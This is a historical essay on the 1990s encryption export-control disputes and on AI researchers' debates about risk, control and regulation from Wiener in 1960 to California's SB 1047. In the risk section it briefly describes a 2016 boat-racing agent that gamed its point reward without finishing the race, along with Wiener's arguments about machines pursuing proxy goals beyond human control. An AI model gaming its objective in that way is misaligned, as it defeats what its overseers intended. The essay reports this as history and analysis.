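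Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter containing code, but not the same chapter in electronic form. He lost in the district court and appealed. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held unanimously in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They also warned that national security could outweigh the right to publish, and sent the case back to the lower court because the export rules had just changed.

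Bernstein's victory lost its force as a precedent when the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, which meant withdrawing the 1999 opinion. The government then loosened its export rules, and in April 2000 the court returned the case to Patel without a decision. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in 2002 the government's lawyer gave repeated assurances that Bernstein was free to continue his work, and in 2003 Patel dismissed the case because nobody was threatening him. According to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), Bernstein said he hoped that officials would keep their word and leave him alone.

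### Why the government loosened the controls

The first big change came in November 1996, when President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. Patel's ruling against the State Department's rules came three weeks later, so it can't have caused the move. The administration was still trying to win support for escrow, so the Commerce Department then let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for escrow.

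In September 1999 the White House gave up that bargain. New rules, which took effect on 14 January 2000, let companies sell retail encryption products of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review. People who published encryption source code freely no longer needed a licence and only had to notify the government, though licensing remained for other cases.

The cryptographers' lawsuits probably explain the source code exception. EFF, the civil liberties group that built the DES-cracking machine, supported Bernstein, and its index of the filings lists an October 1999 government motion to delay the rehearing due that December. The court postponed the rehearing until March, and in the meantime the government removed the rule most likely to be struck down. Cryptographers had also shown that the permitted keys were weak, and Zimmermann's program had made the strongest encryption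 free to anyone with a computer.

The exception for retail products owed more to business. Software companies lobbied throughout the decade and forecast that the controls would cost them billions of dollars. Foreign competition strengthened their argument. In 1999 Lance Hoffman of George Washington University and his colleagues counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, so foreign buyers who couldn't get an American program could often buy another instead. More than half the members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, sponsored the Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, which would have ended most of the controls. It never passed, but it gave the administration good reason to relax the controls before Congress did. Diffie and Landau describe the rules of 2000 as the result of a tug of war between the government and the computer industry,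 and the industry regarded them as a victory. Without the industry's lobbying, cryptographers might well have won little more than the right to post their code.

The companies' forecast that export controls would help foreign competitors was only partly tested. American companies kept their lead in software, but the government lifted most of the controls before internet commerce had grown very large.

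### The flaws that the export limits left behind

Cryptographers had warned that the controls would make everyone's communications less secure. In 2015, fifteen years after the government loosened the export rules, two teams found that the old rules were still weakening security.

In the 1990s, web browsers and servers had to support weak "export-grade" encryption so that American software could talk to the versions sold abroad. For public keys, the export limit was usually 512 bits. Many companies never removed the old option. *A Messy State of the Union* (2015), by Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, described a flaw that became known as FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could make them use an export-grade key, because many browsers accepted one they had not requested. Breaking such a key took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. Researchers at the University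 of Michigan scanned the internet and found that 26 percent of all servers offering secure web connections still accepted these keys, including 37 percent of those with certificates that browsers trusted.

Two months later another group announced Logjam, a similar flaw in the method that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues reported that 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculation on that number, the team could break a connection in about a minute. The attack exposed 7 percent of the million most popular websites that used secure connections.

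These measurements are strong evidence on the cost test, and the cryptographers' forecast was right. But the export rules caused the harm together with programmers' mistakes in checking keys and companies' decision to keep an obsolete option for fifteen years. The researchers counted exposed servers, not victims, so nobody knows how many people criminals or spies harmed this way.

### What investigators lost

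Officials had predicted that criminals would use encryption to hide evidence, and at first they seemed to be wrong. Blaze noted that investigators encountered encryption in only six of the 3,194 wiretaps in the federal report for 2010, and that it never kept them from the evidence. He argued that police had adapted, because a suspect's messages usually exist in readable form somewhere, such as on a phone or computer.

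Encryption obstructed more wiretaps after messaging apps began to encrypt by default. In 2019, American courts authorised 3,225 wiretaps. Investigators reported encryption in 464 cases and could not read the messages in more than 400 of them. Officials had predicted this problem, but too early. The figures don't show how many investigations failed as a result, since police may have had other evidence. They also leave out cases in which police didn't apply for a wiretap because they expected encryption to defeat it.

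Other police figures have been less reliable. In 2017 and early 2018, FBI director Christopher Wray told audiences that encryption had kept the bureau out of nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in a single year. In May 2018 the bureau admitted that it had counted devices more than once, and the *Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. That is still many devices, and some may have belonged to murderers or child abusers.

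Police have also found ways around encryption. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug traffickers, and read messages as users sent them. By June 2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests, according to Europol, the European Union's police agency. Hacking on that scale is expensive and legally contentious, and it doesn't help a local detective unlock a single phone.

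### Newer demands for access

The dispute resumed in 2014, when Apple and Google announced that they would encrypt the contents of phones by default. FBI director James Comey complained that this would "allow people to place themselves beyond the law" and asked Congress to require a means of access. Fifteen specialists, including Diffie, Rivest, Blaze and Landau, answered in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) that such access would be riskier than in the 1990s because so much more now depended on secure networks. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, then dropped the case when another company unlocked it. A bill introduced in June 2020 could have compelled companies to break their own encryption (R Street Institute, *What are the Crypto Wars?*, 2021), but Congress did not pass it.

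In 2024 American officials revealed that Chinese government hackers had entered the networks of several American telephone companies. At some of the companies, the hackers had reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Opponents of escrow had feared this kind of breach, although these systems held call data rather than encryption keys. That December federal officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging apps.

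Britain went further than the United States. In January 2025 its government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, reportedly including those of users abroad. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers in February instead of weakening it. The American government objected and announced in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but by October newspapers were reporting a new order limited to British users.

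In the European Union, the dispute has been mostly about scanning. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for images of child abuse, even in encrypted messages. The usual way to do this is to check each image on the user's phone before the app encrypts it. Supporters argue that this leaves the encryption intact. Fourteen specialists, several of them veterans of the 1990s disputes, had already argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) that governments could turn the same software to other kinds of content, and that offenders could evade it. More than 500 scientists made similar objections in an open letter in September 2025. That November the member governments agreed to negotiate with the European Parliament on the basis of a version without compulsory scanning. The Commission had also promised a plan, due in 2026, for technology that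 would give police lawful access to encrypted data.

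## AI researchers' early debates about risk and control, 1960 to 2022

In May 1960 Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician known for his work on control and communication in machines, warned readers of *Science* that people might lose control of machines that learn. Nobody was proposing to restrict such research by law then, and hardly anyone did for about sixty years. AI researchers therefore argued mainly with one another about whether the danger was real and whether talking about it would bring in outsiders.

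### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the comfortable belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. His main evidence was a program that played checkers. It scored positions by weighing several factors, went back over earlier games, and changed the weights to fit the games that players had won. After ten to twenty hours of this it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener's argument then went roughly as follows:

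1. A learning machine arrives at strategies that its designer did not choose and may not understand.
2. It also works much faster than people do. They may work out what it was doing only after it has finished, when criticism is useless.
3. Having an off switch is not enough, because the operator has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient whose muscles are sound but who cannot feel where his limbs are, and so falls over.
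4. The machine pursues the goal it has, which may not be the one its owner had in mind. A bottle factory set to maximise production could bankrupt its owner with bottles that nobody wants. A machine that learned from war games might "win a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice the country it was defending.

Wiener concluded that people who cannot intervene in time must make sure beforehand that the machine's goal is the one "which we really desire", and not an imitation of it. His argument did not assume that machines want anything. But he also compared them to clever slaves who end up managing their masters, and cited the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prophecy that machines would take over, which gave his critics an easier target. He proposed no rules, but wanted scientists to think harder about where their work might lead and to stop assuming that using new powers faster was better.

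Arthur Samuel of IBM, the programmer who had lost to his own checkers program, published his refutation in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints its main argument. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Anyone who disagreed, he thought, believed either in magic or that human will was an illusion.

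This argument answers Butler well but the bottle factory example poorly. The owner wanted to make money but told the machine to make bottles, so it could ruin him even while following its programmer's instructions exactly and deriving every subsidiary goal by the rules.

Samuel's other claim, that a machine can do nothing until somebody has worked out how and told it, fitted the programs of his day. He discussed a possible exception in *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* article. Some researchers were building machines out of artificial neurons, whose connections grew stronger when they gave the right response. Samuel accepted that someone might in theory build such a machine as complex as the brain, and that it might act independently of people. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

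Today's leading AI systems descend from those machines. They are still much simpler than a brain, but they learn to write essays and prove theorems without step-by-step instructions. Engineers decide how a system will learn and find out afterwards what it has learned. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory, trained a network of this kind on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The boat circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets and catching fire, and scored about 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. Wiener had described this kind of victory on points in 1960.

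Samuel didn't change his mind. In a 1962 abstract he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had seen no great harm in computers in 1952 but later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation, and that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified". The story of a late obsession is doubtful, because Wiener had already warned in 1949 that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask". According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he wrote this in an essay for the *New York Times*, which never ran it.

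The same essay forecast factories with almost no workers and an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty". In 1981, Samuel had the stronger argument about jobs. Neither man had evidence about control, because no computer of the time was capable enough to test the question.

### Weizenbaum, McCarthy and the word "obscene"

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that people should keep doing some kinds of work even if machines became good at it. In 1966 he had published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning a user's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with programs like it.

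In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum objected to two kinds of project. The first replaced people with computers in work that depends on respect, understanding and love, such as psychotherapy or judging in court. The second had side effects that were plainly irreversible and hard to foresee, and he made an exception only for projects that met a pressing need nothing else could meet. His main example of the second kind was speech recognition research, which the Defense Department was funding. He appealed to scientists to refuse such work and did not ask Congress to ban it.

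John McCarthy, who named AI and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, titled his review of Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* "An Unreasonable Book". He argued that computers should not do tasks that nobody should do, but he saw no objection to a computer therapist that cured people. Weizenbaum's readiness to call some research "obscene" frightened him. McCarthy warned that moralising which is "both vehement and vague" invites "authoritarian abuse", and that activist officials could stretch the word "obscene" to cover whatever they disliked. His defence of scientific freedom included a forecast much like the one Joshua Lederberg had given the Senate in 1968.

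Weizenbaum (1976) answered McCarthy point by point in *A Response to John McCarthy*. He said he had never claimed that computers could not reason as well as people, and he saw no limit to the intelligence they might reach. But he argued that a computer would learn about the world so differently from a human being that its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns. On therapy, he replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that the harm done by a cure matters too. He warned that a patient treated by a machine may come to regard himself as an object. He resented McCarthy's attempt to trace the book to New Left politics, and said he wanted the views he criticised to be discussed rather than suppressed.

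Other computer scientists were less hostile than McCarthy. Buchanan, another member of the Stanford department, recommended the book in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), even to readers who would not find it alarming, because it would challenge them to sharpen their moral criteria.

Weizenbaum was right about eavesdropping. In his reply, he cited a 1975 newspaper report that the NSA was using computers to sort almost all non-telephone messages leaving the United States, and argued that only a technical obstacle protected phone calls. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and reported in 2015 showed that the agency had been turning calls into searchable text for about a decade.

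Computer therapy has turned out more as McCarthy hoped. In a 2025 Dartmouth trial with about 200 people, a chatbot designed for therapy reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety more than a waiting list did. The trial measured symptoms, not what patients came to think of themselves, so it did not test Weizenbaum's objection. McCarthy's own forecast has mostly not come true, because no official seems to have used Weizenbaum's argument to stop research. The closest case is an Illinois law of August 2025 that forbids companies to offer therapy by AI but does not restrict research.

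### The software for missile defence

In the 1980s, computer scientists campaigned against a project their own field stood to profit from. In March 1983, President Reagan had proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles that critics called Star Wars. Computers would have to track thousands of objects and direct weapons at them within minutes. David Parnas, an expert on software design who had long advised the Navy, was paid $1,000 a day to serve on a panel on how to do this. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and explained why in eight short essays.

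Parnas, who did not object to military work, argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the missile-defense software. Its designers could not know what the enemy's warheads and decoys would look like, and only a nuclear attack would test it realistically. Programmers usually make large systems reliable by fixing the faults that show up in use, but this one had to work the first time, too fast for anyone to step in. He also thought an untrustworthy shield was worse than none, because Americans would not dare to give up their missiles, while the Soviet Union would have to assume the shield might work and would build more.

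Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that began among researchers in Palo Alto in 1981, took up Parnas's case. In October 1985, Parnas and Weizenbaum debated two of the project's defenders at MIT. Thousands of academic scientists, many of them physicists, pledged to refuse the programme's money. The panel that Parnas had left reported in December that the software was feasible if designers let the parts of the system work independently, so that one failure would not bring down the rest. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment came closer to Parnas's view, finding a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real battle.

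Congress kept paying for the research, but the government never built the full shield. Cost and the end of the Cold War were major reasons, so Parnas's prediction was never tested. His campaign differs from most of the others in this history because the researchers wanted politicians to stop a project and used technical arguments that other specialists could check. They also had a specific system to criticise. Wiener had made a similar point in 1960 about machines too fast to correct, but his only examples were a checkers program and some fables.

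### The AAAI panel of 2009

AI researchers next examined the question as a profession in 2008, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of the field and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. Nearly all of its roughly two dozen members were established AI researchers, including Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, who both later became prominent sceptics. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, in a deliberate reference to the biologists' conference of 1975.

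In its interim report, published that August, the panel was sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever smarter machines, and about large-scale loss of control. Members suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Horvitz told the *New York Times* that some technologists' ideas about the future resembled the Rapture, the belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven.

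The panel nevertheless recommended more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems, to avoid surprises. It also recommended work on how people and machines should hand control to each other, and on criminal misuse, privacy, and liability for machines' mistakes. This was close to what Wiener had asked for, and the members could recommend it without sharing his fears. But the panel had no money to give and no power over anyone, and few laboratories took up the work for several years.

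### The 2015 letter and overpopulation on Mars

By 2014 neural networks had begun to recognise images and speech far better than older methods, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that machines much smarter than people could destroy humanity. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk made similar warnings. In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, published an open letter that thousands of people eventually signed, including many leading AI researchers. The signatories wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and asked for research on making them reliable and controllable, but did not ask for regulation. Musk gave $10 million for the research.

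Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the best-known reply that March. He said he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implied that the problem was far away and that nobody could usefully work on it yet. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, later objected that the field was more like a project to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

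Ng's word "evil" also misdescribed the letter's concern. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank, complained that critics kept refuting the plots of films such as *The Terminator*, whereas serious writers were worried about machines indifferent to people. Eden also objected to an American think tank calling Musk and Hawking "fear-mongering luddites", because the insult suggested that the subject was not worth debating. Ng had been more careful, since his claim was about timing and could be checked against events. Within ten years every leading AI company employed people to keep its models under control, so the problem was neither as remote nor as hard to work on as he had supposed.

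### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle what experts believed. Bostrom had relied partly on a survey he ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller, and Etzioni objected that few of its respondents were leading researchers. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a question on his behalf to its 193 fellows, whom it elects for their contributions to the field. The question was when they thought superintelligence would be achieved, using Bostrom's definition of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty replied.

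| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and reported that 92.5 percent of the fellows thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". His article appeared in *MIT Technology Review* that September under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

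Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine in November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked the fellows when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. His own survey had also asked about consequences, and more than half of respondents gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

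Dafoe and Russell were right about what the poll showed. Three-quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence at some point, and someone who expects it in thirty years may be very worried. Etzioni had the better sample of senior researchers, though, and his figures are good evidence that most of them thought superintelligence was remote.

A larger survey that year, by Katja Grace and her colleagues, received responses from 352 researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. Many researchers therefore agreed with Etzioni that such machines were far off and with Russell that there was reason to worry about them.

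### Stanford's advice on regulation

In September 2016, a panel of 17 specialists writing for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. They judged that attempts to regulate "AI" in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ greatly from one use to another. Self-driving cars and programs that read X-rays need different rules, and existing agencies already deal with cars and medical devices. The panel wanted those agencies to hire people who understood AI.

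This was sound advice about the systems of 2016, which mostly did one job each, but it assumed they would stay that way. Brundage, who had moved to OpenAI, argued in the dissertation *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the field had neglected the problem of publishing systems that can adapt to many tasks. No single agency is responsible for a program that can write advertisements, computer code and fake news.

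### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar. Beforehand, the organisers collected proposed principles from earlier reports and asked the participants to comment. Small groups then revised them, and the institute kept only those that at least 90 percent of the participants supported. The final 23 principles cover research, ethics and long-term issues. They include cooperation between teams to avoid cutting corners on safety, avoiding strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, and strict control of systems that improve themselves. Thousands of people signed the principles, and in 2018 the California legislature passed a resolution supporting them.

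Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, say the conference repeated the faults of the biologists' version. The organisers chose the guests, the public had no part in it, and the principles were too vague to apply. Blue and Hogan ask, for example, what counts as a "healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers, and why officials should be expected to cooperate with an industry they may need to oppose. They also say that much of the programme dealt with ways to get round regulation, but the session they quote on law does not support this, since it was about updating legal systems to keep pace with AI.

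Their criticism that the AI principles were vague is harder to answer. The biologists' statement of 1975 was specific enough for an NIH committee to adopt it the next day. The AI principles contained nothing that an inspector could check, and no agency was ready to adopt them. The companies that were beginning to lead the field also did not depend on federal grants. The conference did not agree on a moratorium, and the institute did not call for one until March 2023, when it sought a pause in training the most powerful models.

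### GPT-2

OpenAI made the field's first well-known attempt to hold back a model. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which it had trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word, and which could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released only a small version. It called the decision an experiment and hoped to start a discussion about publication before more powerful models arrived.

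Many researchers scorned OpenAI's decision to withhold its full language model. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Nvidia accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing other scientists, who could not check its results without the model. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon called his blog post *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. Others suspected a publicity stunt. The restriction was easy to get around. In August, two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

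OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The critics had been right about GPT-2 itself but less right about the kind of danger, because within five years spammers and government propagandists were using its successors. The delay did little harm to other researchers, who waited nine months for the full model and could use smaller versions in the meantime. Brundage, who took part in the decision, wanted developers to think through good and harmful uses before publishing. The biologists of 1974 had been similarly cautious, but they got every laboratory to pause, whereas OpenAI acted alone. From 2020, OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and customers paid to use it there. This protected OpenAI's business as well as the public, so it is weak evidence of how far the company would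 have gone at its own expense.

### What researchers expected of the machines

In 1964 most of the people building AI expected it to arrive sooner than it did. Burck reported that Herbert Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, still stood by forecasts he had made in 1957, which had three years left to run. Marvin Minsky of MIT thought that within thirty years computers would be smarter than people in many ways. Samuel, whom the article presented as a moderate, expected business people to be discussing their work with computers in about twenty years. The most accurate forecast of the period came from friends of Wiener who were working on machine chess and gave a range instead of a date.

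| Forecast | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener's friends, 1960: master-level chess | 1970 to 1985 | A program earned the American master title in 1983 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer as world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957: an important new theorem | 1967 | A program proved a conjecture some sixty years old in 1996, and by late 2026 AI had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics |
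| Samuel, 1964: discussing business tasks with a computer | About 1984 | Common only after 2022 |
| Minsky, by 1964: smarter than people in many ways | About 1994 | True by late 2026 |
| Grace's respondents, 2016: as good as the best students in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest | About 2050 | An AI system solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 contest, some after time was up |

By the 2010s the error had reversed, and researchers underestimated progress. Professional forecasters did no better. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley paid forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of high-school competition problems by June 2022. They expected about 13 percent correct, and the best system reached 50 percent. The AAAI fellows did better when asked about superintelligence. None of them expected it by 2026, and by December of that year no system was much smarter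 than the best people in practically every field. But machines had overtaken experts in several fields, and the 54 fellows who answered "more than 25 years" will be right only if superintelligence does not arrive before 2041.

Wrong predictions about how quickly AI would develop are little guide to how dangerous it is. Simon was thirty years early about chess, but that did not make Wiener wrong about bottle factories. Ng and Etzioni misjudged how soon controlling AI would become a practical problem, but their error does not show that AI will cause a catastrophe. By December 2026 nobody had lost control of an AI system on the scale that Wiener or Bostrom feared. That is weak evidence for the sceptics' view, because for almost all of the sixty-six years since 1960 no system was capable enough to get out of control.

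AI researchers were becoming less sure that the technology would turn out well. Grace and her colleagues repeated their survey in the summer of 2022 and received 738 replies. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2059, a shift of only about two years from the earlier survey. Yet 48 percent now put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

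## AI researchers and proposed AI laws, 2023 to 2026

Four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, AI researchers were arguing in public about whether governments should make them stop their work. Until then, politicians had shown little interest in restricting how companies trained AI models. By December 2026, California, New York and the European Union had passed laws on the subject, federal officials had forced one company to withdraw its two best models, and more than a thousand employees of the leading companies had asked for a way to slow the whole field.

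### The two statements of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2017 Asilomar AI conference, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, researchers would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. Politicians would start setting up regulators, tracking large stocks of computing power and making companies liable for harm.

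The AI letter was a strong form of the prudence framing. It held that companies should develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Several of the biologists who asked for a halt to experiments in 1974 had wanted to do those experiments themselves, whereas most of the 31,810 people who eventually signed the AI letter were not training large models and had nothing to give up. Signatories included Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, a founder of modern neural network research. Elon Musk also signed, and set up a new AI company, xAI, the same month. No laboratory stopped its work in response to the letter.

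On 30 May 2023, researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field. Martin Hellman, who had quarrelled with the NSA over his own papers in 1977, also signed, but no leader of Meta did. The statement named no policy, so people who disagreed about laws could sign it.

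### Hysteria, hype and capture

Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, answered the pause letter within weeks. Ng (2023), in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, called its premises "sensationalistic and unrealistic", which is the hysteria framing. He also made three forecasts:

- A pause would be unworkable unless governments enforced it. This is settled in his favour, since nobody paused voluntarily.
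- An enforced pause would slow valuable innovation. No government tried one, so this remains untested.
- Six months would make little difference in a "decades-long journey toward AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, a machine that can match people at most kinds of thinking. This is still open, but the evidence has moved against him. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by company employees, that the leading laboratories were "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

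Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, called the idea that AI could threaten humanity "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023).

Some researchers who described fears of AI as hysteria wanted more regulation. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, whose work the pause letter cited, complained of "fearmongering and AI hype" in Fox Business's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, issued through Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They thought fear of imaginary machines would distract governments from harm that companies were already doing.

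That autumn Ng and LeCun also questioned the companies' motives. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported Ng's claim that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with free, openly published models. LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules written for its own benefit. He forecast that "a small number of companies will control AI" if they succeeded. Some European biologists had suspected their American colleagues of something similar in 1974. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, which was a good answer for himself but did not address the companies' motives. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest, because it gave its models away and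 would suffer from rules on doing so.

Ng next attacked licensing, calling it a "massively, colossally dumb idea" in *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, a November 2023 column in TheWrap. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI, which required companies training the very largest models to report their plans and safety tests to the government but did not require licences. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months later. The same column included a forecast by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, who wrote that if language models could only bring out abilities already present in their training data, "the gravy train will run out soon". But three years later the models were much better.

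### California's SB 1047

The charge of regulatory capture implied that the leading AI companies would welcome a law on the most expensive models. In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, introduced such a bill, Senate Bill 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the bill also covered versions that another company had spent at least $10 million modifying. Few if any existing models were large enough to meet the training thresholds, and a start-up or university was very unlikely to build one.

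The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, imposed duties at each stage of a model's life:

1. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol.
2. Before releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as an attack with biological weapons or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
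3. Every year, it had to hire an outside auditor to check its compliance.
4. Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident, it had to report it to the state attorney general.
5. Throughout, it could not punish employees who reported dangers.

The attorney general could sue a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

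Opponents had already weakened the bill. Earlier versions would have created a new state agency for frontier models and made it perjury to lie in a safety certificate. Some investors had told founders that they might go to prison, which was exaggerated, since the clause punished only deliberate false statements. In August the legislature removed both provisions, partly at Anthropic's suggestion, and replaced a requirement for "reasonable assurance" of safety with the milder "reasonable care".

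Researchers split much as they had in 2023. Hinton, Bengio and Russell, with the law professor Lawrence Lessig, wrote that the bill was light-touch relative to the danger. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies asked the governor to sign it. They argued from prudence, and added that the companies had already promised to do most of what the bill required.

Ng opposed the bill, arguing that lawmakers should regulate uses of the technology and not the technology itself. An electric motor can go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, he pointed out, and nobody makes its manufacturer guarantee how it will be used. This was a good argument against holding developers responsible for everything their customers do, but a weaker one against a bill limited to mass casualties and very large losses, because a model that can help a novice make a weapon is more like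 the explosive than the motor. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had built the dataset behind much of the progress in image recognition, predicted that the bill would harm universities, small companies and open-source developers. Open-source developers publish their models for anyone to download, so they cannot shut down every copy. The final text addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies a developer controlled, but Li also feared that large companies would stop sharing their models if they might be liable for what others did with them.

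OpenAI also opposed the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). The company wanted federal rules instead and warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. This was a version of the competition argument, with Texas rather than a foreign country as the rival. Google and Meta opposed the bill too. After the amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but said it was not certain.

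The companies' response to the first serious bill is poor evidence for the charge of capture. Those that LeCun had accused of frightening politicians into regulating mostly opposed the bill or gave it lukewarm support. Its thresholds also exempted the small competitors they supposedly wanted to burden. They may still have wanted a different law, but by 2024 they did not act as if they expected to gain from this one.

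The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024).

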